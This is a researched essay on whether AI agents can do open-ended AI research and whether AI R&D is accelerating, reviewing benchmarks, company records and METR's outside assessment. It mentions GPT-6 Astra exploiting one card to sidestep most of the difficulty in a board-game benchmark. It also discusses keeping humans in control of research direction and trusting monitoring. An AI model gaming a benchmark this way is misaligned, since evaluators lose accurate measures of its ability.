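The shadow evaluations consist of two main runs, two pilot runs and the repeat in Codex. Before the experiment, the coauthors' median estimate was that an agent had a 30% chance of producing a paper its reviewer would accept. If that estimate was right, two failures in a row would happen about half the time. The low scores and the similar pattern of mistakes are more informative than the two rejections alone, but they come from only two research questions. InnovationEval has so far used only one research question.

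The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Members of the core team running the experiment had also argued publicly that runaway self-improvement is unlikely to be imminent. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan acknowledge this and call the findings tentative. The team recruited coauthors who disagreed, released the reviews and many of the logs, and wants future teams to include people who expect the opposite result. But seven of the twelve coauthors surveyed had predicted that any failure would come from a lack of creativity or judgement, which is also how the team later explained the failures. Other people reading the same logs might have classified the failures differently.

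According to Kirgis and his colleagues, Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI R&D, so they couldn't test the company's strongest model in their main runs. The limits may also have contributed to Fable 5's poor work on their scaffold.

Epoch AI did use Fable 5, and it isn't clear whether the limits lowered its score in InnovationEval. The limits didn't block all AI research, since Fable 5 came first by a wide margin in the August speedrun, but they might have affected it more on a task whose stated goal was a new training technique. Fable 5's failure therefore deserves the least weight of the experiment's results. The main result doesn't depend on it, because GPT-5.6 Sol, from a different company, reached only 15%, and GPT-6 Astra fell short even with knowledge of the answer.

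It is also uncertain how much AI progress depends on open-ended research. Kapoor and Narayanan expect agents to speed up progress on narrow goals, such as making existing systems cheaper to run, but don't expect an explosion. They argue that even a hundredfold speed-up in the parts agents can do would have little overall effect if many other bottlenecks remained, as in economic models where tasks can't substitute for one another. Their experiments support the claim that such a bottleneck exists, but don't measure how much it slows the rest of the work.

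### Later models

Companies have released several stronger models since these experiments. Kirgis and his colleagues planned to repeat theirs on more papers with Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, but no results seem to have appeared by early December 2026. The most recent models in InnovationEval are GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the answer. To test newer models fairly, Epoch AI will need to find a technique invented after each new generation's training data ended.

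Indirect evidence suggests that some of the weaknesses are shrinking. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 already beats the best human experts at designing experiments on a problem that people have chosen. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) uses tasks from Epoch AI's own work, including planning research projects. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on average, whereas AI had failed every task in an earlier, smaller attempt by one of Epoch AI's researchers. Epoch AI then tested Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra in the same way. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

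## Tests of research judgement and of learning from few examples

The experiments on open questions didn't settle whether agents fail because they cope badly with novelty or because they lack research habits that training could supply. Another approach is to test the same models on both novel problem solving and research judgement. If research judgement depends on fluid ability, models that do badly on novel problems should also show poor research judgement.

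Jack Clark of Anthropic expects some such link. In his newsletter Import AI (August 2026), he discussed DiG-bench, which tests discovery in games. Leading models succeeded about 20% of the time on its seventh tier, while some people succeeded 100% of the time. Clark guessed that models would match people by mid-2027 and that recursive self-improvement should then begin in earnest.

### How ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 work

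The Decoder describes ARC-AGI-2, a set of grid puzzles, as a test of combining familiar concepts in new ways. The solver has all the information from the start, so the test measures what ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* calls "passive fluid intelligence".

ARC-AGI-3 also tests the search for information. A player has to work out the rules of each game, guess the goal from rare signs of success, and plan a way to reach it. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, and a system does better if it needs fewer actions. This scoring method comes close to Chollet's definition of intelligence because it accounts for the experience a system uses, though not for what the system learned in training.

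Scores on both tests have risen very quickly. On ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5 scored 9.9% in August 2025 (AI Stats), and GPT-5.5 scored 85% in April 2026 (There's An AI For That). On ARC-AGI-3, every leading model scored below 1% when the test came out, according to R&D World. By September, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%, according to OpenAI figures reproduced by the software company Vellum.

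GPT-6 Astra needed maximum reasoning effort to reach 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard scaffold, where the model keeps only the notes it writes. At low effort it scored 17.5%, and the run cost about $38,000, more than the run at maximum effort. Reasoning effort mattered much less in the scaffold that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves. The model scored at least 96.7% there at every effort setting, and the runs cost $17,000 to $23,000. Human testers cost roughly $13 per game attempted, plus a $5 bonus per game completed.

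With its reasoning preserved, Astra needed on average 52% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. ARC Prize had expected action counts to keep separating people from AI, but it now finds that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. However, the games have fixed rules and definite goals, whereas a researcher often has to decide what the goal should be.

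### Learning a board game with practice

Epoch AI's EBR-bench tests slower learning with *Earthborne Rangers*, a card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. The part Epoch AI uses takes an experienced player two to four hours, and mastering the game can take dozens of attempts. The game is obscure enough that models probably didn't learn it in training. Agents get the rulebook and a notebook and play repeatedly, and only their last few games count. The model doesn't change between games, so it can only carry over what it learns through its notes or summaries of earlier play.

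Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (Ou and Burnham, July 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no improvement over 30 games. All three stayed far below an expert's score of 20 out of 21 objectives. The agents also explored very little. Opus 4.8 tried only about a quarter as many starting decks as some older models, even though the choice of deck can double the achievable score. A strategy guide that was close to an answer key helped the agents achieve only 2 to 3.5 more objectives. This suggests that they struggled to use good notes as well as to write them.

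Newer models learn from practice. Epoch AI now compares an agent's best score at the end of ten games with its best score when it gets only two. In July, the difference was around zero or negative. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that by October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from the extra practice in one setting, and other leading models two or three. Leading models now score above the median of the 13 people who completed Epoch AI's human trial.

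GPT-6 Astra also discovered that one card let it avoid much of the game's difficulty. It got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts, according to a summary on *Benjamin Ou*, Epoch AI's page listing Ou's work. Earlier models had used the same card without working out its full potential. Epoch AI has since banned the card, although the best human player had used it too.

### Anthropic's next-step test

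Anthropic tested models' research judgement using records of its own researchers' work. The records came from sessions between January and March 2026 in which researchers used Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic picked 129 moments when the researcher took a step that sent the work off course for a while. It gave each model only the work up to that moment and had it propose a next step. A separate Claude model, with access to the session's outcome, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's step was better.

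Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the human choice 51% of the time. Mythos Preview, Anthropic's best model in April 2026, did so 64% of the time.

Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researchers had chosen badly, so these figures don't show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers. Anthropic also tested the models on 127 moments when the researcher's step was strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If that figure holds for Mythos Preview, the model would beat the researchers overall only if more than two-thirds of their decisions were bad ones like those in the first set.

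The comparison was also uneven, because the judge had evidence that the researcher's step had gone badly but no result for the model's step, which nobody had tried. A Claude judge may also be biased toward suggestions that resemble its own. These problems affect every model in the test, so the improvement, about 17 more wins in 129 comparisons, is more informative than the scores themselves.

### Predicting which ideas will work

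The research-prediction experiment mentioned earlier, in which AI sometimes outperformed experts, allows a more objective comparison because the right answers are known. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers. The task was to predict which idea had performed better on most of the paper's benchmarks.

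Twenty-five experts judged 45 pairs of research ideas about language processing, with a majority vote of five experts deciding each pair. The votes were right on 22 pairs (48.9%), no better than guessing. A version of GPT-4.1 that had trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and could look up related papers was right on 29 (64.4%). The difference is only seven pairs, and picking the best expert on each topic after the fact would have given 27 correct answers. The experts also took only about nine minutes per pair, and judging unfamiliar ideas that quickly is very different from judging ideas in a project they know well.

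On the full set of 1,585 pairs, the trained system was right 77% of the time, and GPT-4.1 without this training about 52%. The second figure may understate what GPT-4.1 knew, because Wen and colleagues asked every question twice, with the two ideas in opposite orders, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. Random guessing would score 25% under this rule. Still, most of the system's skill evidently came from studying past results, which looks like crystallized skill. Training GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning first brought no improvement, perhaps because the reasoning it learned from was poor. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) applies the same approach to much smaller models with eight billion parameters.

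Leading models can now make useful predictions without special training. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked five models how much each of 269 ideas would change the score on a machine-learning task. Claude Opus 5.5 predicted the direction correctly 82% of the time. Its predictions had an *R*² of 0.49, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly in line with the results. If predictions and results both follow a bell curve, then

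average gain from the model's top choice = √*R*² × gain from the best idea

with both gains measured from the average idea. Opus 5.5 would get about 70% of the best possible gain, while Kimi K3, with an *R*² of 0.13, would get 36%. Bansal and colleagues had no human forecasters for comparison.

Predictions can also save computing power once runs are under way. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol chose which of several pre-training runs to continue after seeing the first fifth of each. On average, its choices came very close to the best final result and used 34% to 43% less training than the usual approach of continuing the runs that are currently ahead. Its forecasts brought no such benefit in fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

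### Designing experiments against human experts

Sherburn and Oliver Jaffe's TasteVal goes beyond single predictions to a whole series of experiments. The model being tested describes each experiment in words, and a second model, which is always the same, writes the code and reports the results. Human experts work through the same coding model, so their own coding skill doesn't affect the comparison. There are eight tasks, on topics such as choosing training data, and each attempt gets 40 hours of GPU time. Sherburn and Jaffe recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt as the baseline. The main measure is

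compute multiplier = GPU hours the expert needed ÷ GPU hours the model needed

for the same result. A model that matches the expert's 40-hour result in 20 hours has a multiplier of 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, and its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that, so models are becoming much quicker at reaching a good result. But Opus 5.5's final results were only 14% better than the experts', measured from a naive starting solution, and the quality of final results has doubled only about every 15 months, with no clear acceleration.

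People are still better than models at deciding whether a result is real. The strongest experts measured the noise in their first experiment and later ignored any improvement smaller than the noise. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. In the August speedrun, agents often did measure the noise, so models may be able to do this but not do it reliably.

Sherburn and Jaffe also had a model check 540 of the AI systems' final entries for components not already in the literature. It found none, but it found none in the experts' entries either, so TasteVal gives no evidence that people are more inventive under these conditions.

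A harder version hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, so the models had to build their own measure of progress. Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop isn't statistically significant with so few tasks, and the experts Claude was compared with could see their scores. But researchers often have to build their own measures, so the ordinary version probably overstates how good models are at research.

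### Choosing what to test

TasteVal also leaves the choice of problem to people. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tests more of that choice by giving six models seven recent papers and letting them decide what to investigate. Each agent proposed five small experiments, estimated the chance that each would pass a threshold the agent had set, and ranked them. Other agents then attempted all 415 experiments, regardless of rank.

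Three AI auditors judged an agent's first choice to be the most valuable of its five experiments 38% of the time, compared with 20% expected from a random choice. But they judged the experiment the agent had written down first to be the most valuable about as often, so the ranking may have added nothing. Agents tended to write the most obvious experiments first. Kanke acknowledges that the study has no human baseline and relies on AI for every assessment.

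*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI proposals with papers by human researchers. The proposals often addressed the same problems as the papers for the same reasons, but much less often took the same concrete approach. This shows a difference in taste, though it doesn't show that the human approaches were better.

### Comparing scores model by model

The table shows TasteVal's multipliers alongside the ARC-AGI scores already mentioned and a few others from the same sources. A dash marks a missing score. The ARC-AGI scores may come from different settings, so only large differences between them are informative.

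| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 | TasteVal compute multiplier (experts = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.8% | – | 0.09 |
| GPT-5 | 9.9% | – | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.3% | near 0% | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.2% | 0.5% | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.0% | – | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 7.8% | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 30.2% | 1.29 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 62.7% | 1.60 |

Fluid scores and research scores rise together. The five models with ARC-AGI-3 scores rank in the same order on TasteVal, and the order on ARC-AGI-2 is similar. But a very low fluid score doesn't imply very poor judgement. Claude Opus 4.6 scored almost zero on ARC-AGI-3, yet it designed experiments with 40% of the efficiency of the best experts. Claude Opus 5, which scored 30% on ARC-AGI-3, roughly matched those experts.

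A correlation across models cannot show that research judgement requires fluid ability. Newer models have more training and more practice at long tasks, and either could raise scores on both TasteVal and ARC-AGI. TasteVal's multiplier also rises with the broad Epoch Capabilities Index, so its link with ARC-AGI may reflect only general improvement.

Exceptions are more useful than the overall trend, because a model with good judgement and truly poor fluid ability would show that this level of judgement doesn't require fluid ability. Claude Opus 5 is the nearest example, but its low ARC-AGI-3 score may partly reflect what its scaffold let it remember. Exceptions in the other direction show that a high fluid score is not enough for good research. The ARC-AGI leaderboards include systems built only to solve ARC puzzles, which nobody expects to run a research project. Chan and colleagues also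 note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

Research judgement doesn't look like a single ability either. Claude Opus 5.5 came first in TasteVal and in Bansal and colleagues' predictions. In Kanke's study, however, it and GPT-6 Astra proposed a similar number of experiments, but reviewers thought only 10 of Claude's were non-obvious and went beyond the original paper, compared with 42 of Astra's.

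### Whether judgement comes from training or from thinking

Varying how long a single model thinks gives better evidence than comparing different models, because the model's stored skill stays the same. Claude Opus 5's multiplier on TasteVal rose from 0.58 at low reasoning effort to 1.29 at maximum effort. It reached 2.11 when Sherburn and Jaffe made the model keep thinking while its experiments ran. Extra thinking also raised Opus 5.5's *R*² in Bansal and colleagues' study from 0.35 to 0.49. If research judgement were only a stored reflex, thinking for longer should make little difference.

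This doesn't prove that the models used fluid intelligence. In TasteVal, the model that thought longest also searched the literature much more widely, so it may partly have been finding more stored knowledge to apply. In Bansal and colleagues' study, extra thinking did not help the two weakest models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

Changing the training can also make a large difference, as Wen and colleagues found when they trained GPT-4.1 on past results. Anthropic suggests that research taste may be "just another AI capability", which systems lack for a time and then acquire, as happened with explaining jokes. Sherburn and Jaffe say that companies may not yet be training for research taste directly. The evidence supports Anthropic's suggestion fairly well for predicting results and designing experiments on a given problem, but it doesn't rule out growing fluid ability as part of the cause.

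The tests of the rest of research judgement are too narrow to be conclusive. Claude Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84 on TasteVal, close to the best experts. But its papers failed in the shadow evaluations, where Kirgis and colleagues found that it didn't back out of dead ends effectively. It could design efficient experiments when it had a clear score, but it could not work through an open question to a good answer.

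The parts of judgement that TasteVal leaves out could decide whether progress accelerates. Sherburn and Jaffe put their results into Cunningham and colleagues' model of recursive self-improvement, treating better experimental judgement as extra computing power for experiments. In the model, algorithmic progress was self-sustaining for most plausible values, provided AI directed every experiment and no research money went to people. If a third of the money still went to people, progress was self-sustaining only in the upper half of the plausible range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. Sherburn and Jaffe call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that gains on small tasks with quick scores carry over to research at leading companies.

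## Records from inside AI companies

Only the companies can see whether such gains carry over to their own research, and they choose what to disclose. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reports in *When AI Builds AI* that the evidence depends on patchy, voluntary releases. In *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*, Perrigo (2026) described an October 2026 report on the companies' efforts to build self-improving AI as a rare look at the subject.

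Most of the published figures measure activity, such as how much code AI writes or how long agents run. Progress in AI is harder to measure, and it is even harder to tell how much of it AI caused.

### Code and delegated work at Anthropic and Google

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into production. Before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The typical Anthropic engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Google says AI writes half of its new code, but that figure isn't specific to AI research.

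If each engineer merges eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude writes 80% of it, as Anthropic reports, the other 20% is still 1.6 times everything an engineer merged in 2024, but people are unlikely to be writing more code by hand. Anthropic explains that it can't attribute all of Claude's code and that the remainder includes code that other programs generate automatically, so Claude's real share is probably above 80%. The company's leaders put it at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code.

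Lines of code are a poor measure of research, though. An agent may write fifty lines where a careful engineer would write ten, and Anthropic accepts that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that this would have taken a person four years, but Anthropic would probably never have given anyone the job, so Claude didn't save four years of labour.

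Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that the eightfold rise still implies a large gain. If each line is as useful as before, he calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic gets done. Others at METR disagree. In one common economic model, for example,

research output = code^*α* × other work^(1 − *α*)

where *α* is the share of research that consists of coding. If *α* is one half, eight times as much code with the same amount of other work gives 2.8 times the output. But if the average line is now only a quarter as useful, the gain falls to 1.4 times. The result depends mostly on the usefulness of the extra lines, which the count leaves out.

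Anthropic also tracks how often Claude Code finishes a task without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. In one case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting after another until it found the obscure debugging option responsible. This took about two hours, while Anthropic would normally expect it to take two or three days.

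Claude dealt with an unexplained crash by searching systematically, though such a problem seems to call for fluid intelligence. It could easily tell when it had succeeded, but the agents in the shadow evaluations had no such check. The success rates are less certain than they look, because another Claude model judges success and engineers delegate different work as the models improve.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of AI R&D, not just coding, Claude leads with only high-level supervision. That share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If Claude did that 26% instantly and people did everything else at their old speed, AI R&D would go only 1.35 times as fast. The actual speedup could be larger, because Claude also helps with the other 74%, or smaller, if part of the 26% is work that people would have skipped.

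### Agents and people at OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) explains that such a system could set its own research questions. The automated researcher would therefore do open-ended research, whereas the intern works toward goals that people supply.

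By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. OpenAI was counting how long agents ran, not what they achieved, although Kahn reported the figure as three days of research output per human day. If four agents try the same problem and three fail, the running time of all four counts. Before June, agents had run for less total time than people worked, so the ratio more than tripled in under three months, but nobody suggests that OpenAI's research sped up that much.

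The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August. OpenAI links this to its staff's use of agents, but notes that its computing power had also grown a lot. A shortage of GPUs was probably limiting researchers more than a shortage of ideas or of people to write code. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and in the following week the GPUs allocated to them for reinforcement learning fell by 59%. Other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity, so researchers evidently had other experiments waiting, though these may have been less valuable than the ones they replaced.

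OpenAI's agents still need a lot of help. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. METR's time horizon measures only what agents do alone on self-contained tasks. Interventions take up researchers' attention, but they don't always mean that the agent was failing, since a researcher may have had a better idea halfway through.

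OpenAI also sorted its agents' output into Epoch AI's six phases of research. Output grew in every category between January and August, notably in technical help and monitoring training runs. One team stopped holding office hours for colleagues with broken experiments, partly because attendance had been falling. High-level planning remained a very small share of the output.

That last result is weaker evidence than it seems because OpenAI measured tokens, and a decision to abandon a line of research fits in a sentence, while the code for a single experiment can run to thousands of lines. Planning would also be a small share of the words that human researchers write. OpenAI gives more informative evidence when it states directly that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system.

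### How fast people feel and how fast they work

In March 2026, 130 members of Anthropic's research teams estimated how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, so extra work they took on because of AI shouldn't inflate the estimates. But people are bad at judging their own speed. Anthropic itself expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

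Such errors can be large. In a randomized trial by METR (2025), experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects and could use AI tools only on randomly chosen tasks. The tools made them 19% slower, but afterwards they believed the tools had made them about 20% faster, possibly because watching an agent work takes less effort than writing code, so the time feels shorter.

Today's models do not slow developers down. In a follow-up in early 2026, METR found signs that newer models speed developers up, but also that its method had stopped working well. Developers who rely heavily on AI are reluctant to take on tasks they might have to do by hand, so the trial loses the people and tasks that gain the most. Tasks are also hard to time when a developer has several agents running at once. The size of the current speed-up is therefore uncertain, and the trial may well have underestimated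 it.

A survey from May 2026 suggests another reason for caution about self-reports. METR (2026) asked people how much AI tools had changed the speed and value of their work. The median answer was 3 times for speed but only 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on the question. People may use agents most on low-value work, such as tools that are nice to have but that nobody needs. When asked about value with one fixed wording, respondents answered 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027, so they expected further gains but not accelerating ones. METR had some doubts about the size of the answers, partly because its own staff gave lower ones.

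The way a company surveys its staff can influence their answers. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey at Anthropic and recommended different framing, a larger sample and more finely graded answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one, which made the model look less capable. Surveys can err in either direction, although in the one trial where METR could check them, people clearly overestimated the benefit of AI.

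### From faster work to faster progress

Even if Anthropic's researchers worked four times as fast, AI progress would speed up by less, because it also depends on experiments. Estimates of how much less vary widely. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, guesses that people would have to work about five times as fast to double overall progress. It believes a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implies about eight times as fast. Anthropic's own estimate was roughly forty times as fast, about ten times the gain it had observed.

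These estimates imply very different benefits from the same gain in working speed. The last column of the table assumes that progress rises with a fixed power of that speed.

| Source of the estimate | Working speed needed to double progress | Progress if people work 4 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | 5 times | 1.8 times |
| AI Futures Project | 8 times | 1.6 times |
| Anthropic | about 40 times | 1.3 times |

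Redwood Research suspects that Anthropic's fourfold figure overestimates how much faster its staff work, and that its conversion underestimates how much that speedup helps. These errors would partly cancel out. Self-reports can't show whose estimates are right, so it is better to check whether the models themselves are improving faster.

### Whether AI progress has sped up

To test whether AI progress had accelerated, Epoch AI fitted four measures of AI capability with straight lines, lines with a break in the middle, and curves that bend steadily upwards. Three of the four measures showed an acceleration. It coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People invented reasoning models, so this acceleration could have happened without AI labour.

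Industry totals can also grow faster when no individual company's growth has sped up. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold each year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic becomes a larger part of the total, the total grows faster even if both companies grow at their old rates.

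The closest outside examination is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't surprise them.

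The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Alternative analyses gave results between 1.1 and 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. METR suggests two possible reasons for the lower figure. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later rise, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

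Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the data from public models alone fit a single jump at Mythos Preview, with progress otherwise continuing at its old pace. Data from newer internal models rule out that explanation and raise the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

The apple-picking model predicts a single jump when a better agent arrives. A steeper line means a lasting increase in pace, which that model doesn't allow for. It still doesn't establish a self-sustaining acceleration, because about a year of noisy scores is too little to show whether the line keeps getting steeper, and staff and computing power were also growing.

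The index covers tasks with clear answers, and Lorica (2026) cautions in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the findings may not apply to more complex work. If AI research were undergoing the narrow acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues describe, a benchmark index would show it but might not show slower progress elsewhere.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

A faster rise in scores is not enough to establish its cause. METR (2026) explained in July that crediting progress to AI also requires estimating how much human research and training compute contributed. Todd's rival explanations for recent benchmark gains included luck, more computing power, better training for agentic tasks and AI labour.

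Lorica reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. If progress is now twice as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast, AI's contribution would be about a third of the old pace.

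AI probably contributed less at the start of the steeper trend. METR thinks that other factors influenced the acceleration of late 2025. After interviewing the people responsible, Anthropic credited the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to human research, but it wouldn't publish the details. So human ideas may have done much to start the trend, with AI help sustaining it afterwards. That sequence would fit the view that people make occasional important discoveries and skilled agents exploit them.

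Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that most of the METR staff involved agreed with the main estimate, which implies that not everyone did.

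An earlier disclosure shows how much wording can matter. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

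The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, but it mattered because Anthropic uses thresholds to decide when automated research calls for more caution. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

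Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR also found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration in the coming year, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Benchmark scores also lag behind research, because a research gain raises them only once a finished model includes it. AI may therefore be helping more now than the current trend suggests.

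Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, projects from Anthropic's internal data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The data cover too short a period to show whether Claude's share will level off first, for example at 40%, as it might if the remaining tasks need an ability that Claude lacks.

### Why people still choose the direction

At Anthropic and OpenAI, people set the goals and agents do more and more of the work. One Anthropic employee says people have the ideas, and models implement, test and evaluate them about ten times faster than before. The obvious explanation is that the models are worse at choosing goals. Anthropic reports large gaps in Claude's judgement about goals, in engineering as well as research, and the failures in the shadow evaluations also support this explanation. A lasting lack of fluid intelligence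 would produce this division of labour.

The same result would appear if researchers were slow to delegate. At OpenAI, the median researcher uses more than $600 worth of model time per day, while those at the 90th percentile use more than $7,000. They have access to much the same models, so a large part of that difference must come from their jobs and habits. If most researchers haven't yet learned to delegate as much execution as the heaviest users do, they probably haven't tested how much planning they could delegate either. The share of work that Claude leads also rose from 1% to 26% within five months, though the models improved over that time.

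The same split between human planning and AI execution appears in work that has little to do with research. Anthropic studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, and found that people made most of the planning decisions while Claude made most of the execution decisions. Many of those plans almost certainly didn't require rare insight. Someone building a program for their own use decides what it should do because they are the one who wants it. A research company also has goals that an agent can't infer from its training, such as which product to ship next, so people would still do some of the planning even if an agent could learn anything.

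Companies may also have people make the research decisions in order to keep control. OpenAI wants its automated researcher to work under human supervision. Kahn quotes its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who argues that the hard part of automating AI research is keeping people involved, rather than achieving the automation. Pachocki expects AI progress to depend increasingly on how far companies can trust their monitoring. In that case, people could slow research down long after the models had become good enough to direct it. The slowdown could also end suddenly if a company under competitive pressure let the models decide.

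Better records could help separate these explanations. If the heaviest users of agents also delegate much more planning than their colleagues, and their projects do at least as well, habit is probably the main obstacle. If they delegate nearly everything except planning, the models' judgement is a more likely cause. A company could also give computing power to a few research directions that agents chose and a few that people chose, then compare the results a year later. Anthropic's next-step test does something similar for single decisions, but nobody carries out the step the model suggests.

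Even if only people can choose research directions, this may not have slowed research much yet. Anthropic estimates that setting directions is less than 10% of the work. If 5% of research stays human and no other work can replace it, then in Tadepalli's model people with enough AI help can do up to 20 times as much research as they could alone. Anthropic's fourfold estimate, which is probably too high, is well below that limit. So the companies' records would look much the same today whether or not a shortage of human judgement will eventually hold research back.
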